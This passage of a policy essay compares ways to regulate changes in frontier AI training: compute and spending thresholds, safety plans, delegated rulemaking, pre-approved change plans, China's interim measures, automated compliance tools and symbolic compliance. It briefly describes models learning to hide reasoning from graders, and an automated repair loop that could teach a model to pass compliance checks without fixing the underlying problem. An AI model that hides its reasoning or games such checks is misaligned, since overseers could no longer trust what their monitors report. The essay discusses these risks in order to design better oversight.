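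They compare AI developers with banks and drug makers. A pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because its manufacturer changes a procedure, so drug law can focus on the product. A failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so much financial regulation applies to the institution.

A rule about the properties of each model would miss risks that come from a combination of models. A developer might have a powerful agent that knows nothing about dangerous biology and a weaker model that has this knowledge, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone. The rule would also miss a company quietly abolishing an internal body that was supposed to prevent such risks.

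Company-based rules also avoid some difficult questions about computation. One is whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a checkpoint. Another is whether the law covers a small model that uses a more efficient design discovered by a model above the threshold. A spending threshold raises accounting questions, such as how to divide the salary of someone who works on both research and products, but tax authorities and auditors have long experience with those.

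California already uses a mixed test, applying its main duties to companies that have high revenue and have trained a model above the compute threshold.

The developer in the example would remain subject to a company-based law whatever it did in March. But that determines only who has duties, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those duties should be. If the law also required the company to keep training records, the inspector could use them in January to discover the change, and could punish any missing or false entries. Without a duty to record or report such changes, outsiders might never learn of the new method.

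A spending threshold can also miss a small company with an efficient method. If one developer spent $2 billion a year and a rival matched its results on $200 million a year, the rival would have no duties, though its model might be just as dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators may have to revise the threshold, but expect the leading companies to change much more slowly than their models do.

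### A plan the company must follow

California, New York and Illinois require developers to write safety plans and follow them. The rules in these plans stay close to current methods because the people who know those methods write and can revise them.

In California, the March change would break the law if the developer's plan still prohibited it, but the developer could amend the plan first and publish the new version within 30 days. The Attorney General could therefore read about the change in April, well before a yearly inspector would discover it. But if the plan had never mentioned graders, the change would probably not trigger any duty.

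*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the more basic objection that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The criticism of the law is fair for the American states, which mainly require a company to do what it has said it will do, but less fair for the EU, where developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to reduce systemic risks.

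Legislators could strengthen plan-based rules without choosing a training method. They could require every plan to state what graders see, and require companies to announce any change that weakens a safeguard at least 60 days before making it. The developer in the example would then have had to announce its new method in January. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar effect, because signatories must report a material change before customers receive the changed model. If the developer considered its new scoring method material, the AI Office would have a report by April.

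### Letting an agency change the details

A statute can also set a purpose and let an agency revise the details. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the compute threshold and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to classify models, which is far quicker than passing a new statute. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend this period by another three.

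The power to update a measure's value is less useful when the measure itself is outdated. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became so fast that the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises legislators to provide a way to replace a measure as well as update its value.

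California's vetoed SB 1047 would have solved only part of this problem. From 2027, a state agency could have set new compute thresholds, and the old ones would have stayed in force if it did nothing. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost requirement or replaced compute with another measure. The EU's scheme is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it still classifies models one at a time, even though a developer might run dozens of small models together as one system, each far below the threshold.

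American agencies also update rules slowly. They normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the procedure.

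Courts have recently made this kind of updating riskier. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small. The department won in 2011 because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so the department might lose a similar case today. An agency that tried to extend an old definition of "frontier model" to a new method could face a similar lawsuit.

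Congress can reduce this risk by explicitly allowing an agency to define the term. But if it authorises the agency only to update a compute threshold, the agency may be unable to consider anything else. A very broad authorisation could exceed constitutional limits on how much power Congress can hand over.

Letting an agency update the rules would do little about the March change itself. Unless an existing rule covered the scoring of reasoning, the developer would have no new duty, and the agency would have to learn of the change from reports required for other reasons. The agency could then write a rule, but it could punish only conduct after the rule took effect. If the rule took nine months, a developer that revised its post-training every six weeks would make about six more revisions in that time.

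### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer often needs the FDA's permission to sell a device, and needs it again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This works badly for software that learns from new data, because each improvement could require another application.

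In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

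Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. It might plan to retrain the software on images from more types of scanner, and promise to release a new version only if that version still detects at least 90 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA would approve the kind of change and the test without knowing exactly how the retrained software would work. If the manufacturer wanted the software to detect tumours as well, it would normally need to submit a new application to the FDA.

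A frontier developer could submit a similar plan each January. The developer might ask for permission to add new training tasks and graders, as long as the graders were given only final answers and the model passed certain tests. The March change would fall outside the plan, so the developer would need approval before making it. The regulator would learn of the new method in advance and could punish an unapproved change without having to prove it was dangerous.

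But the FDA's approach depends on its power to keep a product off the market. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, and the American framework for reviewing models is officially voluntary. Legislators would have to create a licensing system before they could offer developers an easier way through it.

Medical software also has a narrow purpose, and doctors can often establish the right answer for a scan. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and nobody can fully test it for all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, while frontier AI is fast and changes a lot. The contrast between medical software and frontier AI is similar. A developer would have to predict its own research a year ahead, and a plan broad enough to cover every promising idea would hardly restrict it. Approval would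 be more practical if it applied only to changes that weaken a named safeguard, such as hiding the model's reasoning from graders.

| Design | Does the March change trigger a duty? | When an authority would probably learn of it | What it could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | No new duty, but the general one still applies | The following January | A serious danger, if it could prove one |
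| Company-based rules | Only if the law requires records or reports of such changes | January from records, or earlier from reports | Missing or false records or reports |
| Plan-based rules, as in California | Only if the plan covers graders | April, from the amended plan | A breach of the plan, or failure to publish a change |
| Delegated updating | Not until the agency writes a new rule | Whenever other reports reveal it | Later training that breaks the new rule |
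| Changes approved in advance | Yes, if the change is outside the approved plan | Before March | Making the change without approval |

A law can combine these designs. It could use spending to determine which companies it covers, require them to keep their models monitorable, make each company write a plan for doing so, and let an agency specify which changes need approval. Such a law would become outdated less easily than a ban on one technique, but it would need more skilled officials than any existing authority has.

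### China's interim measures

China has written binding rules faster than the EU or the United States. On 25 November 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technologies that generate or alter text, images and sound. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, treats the rules as a striking case of regulation becoming obsolete almost immediately.

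But China responded within months. Its regulator published draft rules in April 2023, and the Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The measures build on the earlier rules by telling companies to label generated images and videos as those rules require. By comparison, the AI Act took about 40 months.

The Interim Measures have only 24 articles, and some of them concern training. Companies must obtain training data lawfully, take steps to improve its quality, and write clear rules for the people who label it. If a service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. The April draft gave companies three months to retrain a model so that it would not produce such content again, but the final version has no fixed deadline.

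Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, filing has worked much like a licence for public chatbots. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Under a technical document from that year, companies should test a model on at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. Because this test covers only the answers, it would still work after a change of training method, but it would not reveal whether a model had learned to hide its reasoning.

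A company has ten working days to update its filing if the registered information changes. In the example, the regulator would hear about the new scoring method within about two weeks if the original filing had described the old one in enough detail. Officials can also demand an explanation of a company's training data, labelling rules and algorithms. But the Interim Measures exempt research that a company has not offered to the public, so they would not cover a model that only the developer's staff use.

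China gets this speed partly by giving officials wide discretion. Seven government bodies jointly issued the measures without a vote in the legislature. Companies must also uphold "core socialist values", a requirement broad enough to cover almost any political content, which an American court would reject. The measures show that a government can write binding rules on training within months. A democracy could not copy the whole system, but it could copy the short text, the duty to update filings and the expectation that officials will soon revise the rules.

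### Supervision by software

Even well-written rules require compliance checks, and human checks are slow. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that an AI system is likely to have changed by the time a human assessment ends. They propose two connected programs, the Inspector and the Mechanic. The Inspector continuously compares information about the system with the law. If it finds a breach, it alerts the Mechanic, which repairs the data, the model or the documents. The Inspector then checks again, and the process repeats until the system complies.

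An Inspector that could read the grader's settings would have detected the March change on the day the developer made it. OpenAI already uses a similar program to check a single company norm by detecting graders that can see the chain of thought. A law could require such a program to alert the regulator or pause a training run until a person had reviewed it.

The program would still depend on the information it received. Marino and Lane want that information to be complete, current and verifiable, but they say that verifying it without direct access to the data is an open problem. If a developer ran the new method on machines outside the monitored system, the Inspector would report no problems.

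The Mechanic is riskier. If it kept adjusting a model until it passed the Inspector's checks, the model might learn to pass them without the underlying problem being fixed, much as a model can learn to hide reasoning that a grader penalises. Marino and Lane want repaired systems to be ready for automatic release because human review would take time. For a frontier model, it would be safer to use the Inspector to flag problems and have people make the repairs.

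Cheaper checking could also change when legislators act. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future AI systems will plausibly perform many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own, which would ease the trade-off between safety and innovation. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, suggest that some rules should take effect only when AI tools can reliably do the compliance work. Legislators could then pass a demanding rule early without imposing its full cost at once.

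An official would have to decide when the tools were reliable enough for the rule to take effect. Frontier developers would probably build many of the best tools, and they would benefit if the rule started later. A tool that worked well for one training method might fail on the next, so the official would have to keep testing it after declaring it reliable.

Regulators can use AI too, and it could read far more than a small staff. In LawAI's version of the article, O'Keefe and Frazier note that companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated information and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. If having a model read a transcript cost ten cents, an agency could search all 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic examined for about $14,000. People would still have to investigate what the model found, and an agency that used a model from the company under investigation would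 need to check that it had not missed that company's mistakes.

Companies could use the same technology to look for loopholes. They would have some advantage, because regulators publish their rules while developers change their methods in private. Broad principles would help, since a company that found a gap in a specific rule could still breach the general duty.

### Procedures that change nothing

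A company can obey many of these rules on paper without training its models any differently. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, call this "symbolic compliance", meaning that a company creates committees, documents or reviews that satisfy a regulator but don't materially change its practices or risks. In the example, a developer might decide on the new scoring method in February, have a committee approve it in March and file a risk assessment that nobody involved in the decision has read.

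The idea of symbolic compliance comes from research on employment law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that American companies responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by creating personnel procedures, which courts then accepted as evidence of fair treatment even where little had changed. Later research found a similar pattern in privacy law, and Deng and colleagues think the same pattern may already be emerging in AI. Practitioners in the studies they reviewed described teams with too few staff and too little time, and some feared that their work was becoming box-ticking. Practitioners also struggled to keep documents up to date when models changed quickly, so faster training could make symbolic compliance more common.

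Their review covers 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry, and also finds that companies often respond to a regulation before anyone enforces it. Staff used the EU's data protection law and the approaching AI Act to persuade managers to pay for safety and ethics work, and companies wrote internal policies and created specialist jobs. This weakens the argument that a rule has no effect unless an inspector can catch each breach. A developer that expected to explain its reward signals to the AI Office next year might start recording them now.

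The evidence is weaker for frontier developers. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues say more research is needed on companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while only two used controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is what practitioners said about their own work. A company that wanted to comply only symbolically would also create new policies and job titles.

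Deng and colleagues would therefore make companies justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified. An inspector could ask a frontier developer how many proposed training changes its review committee had delayed, altered or rejected in the past year, and then check the answer against the training logs.
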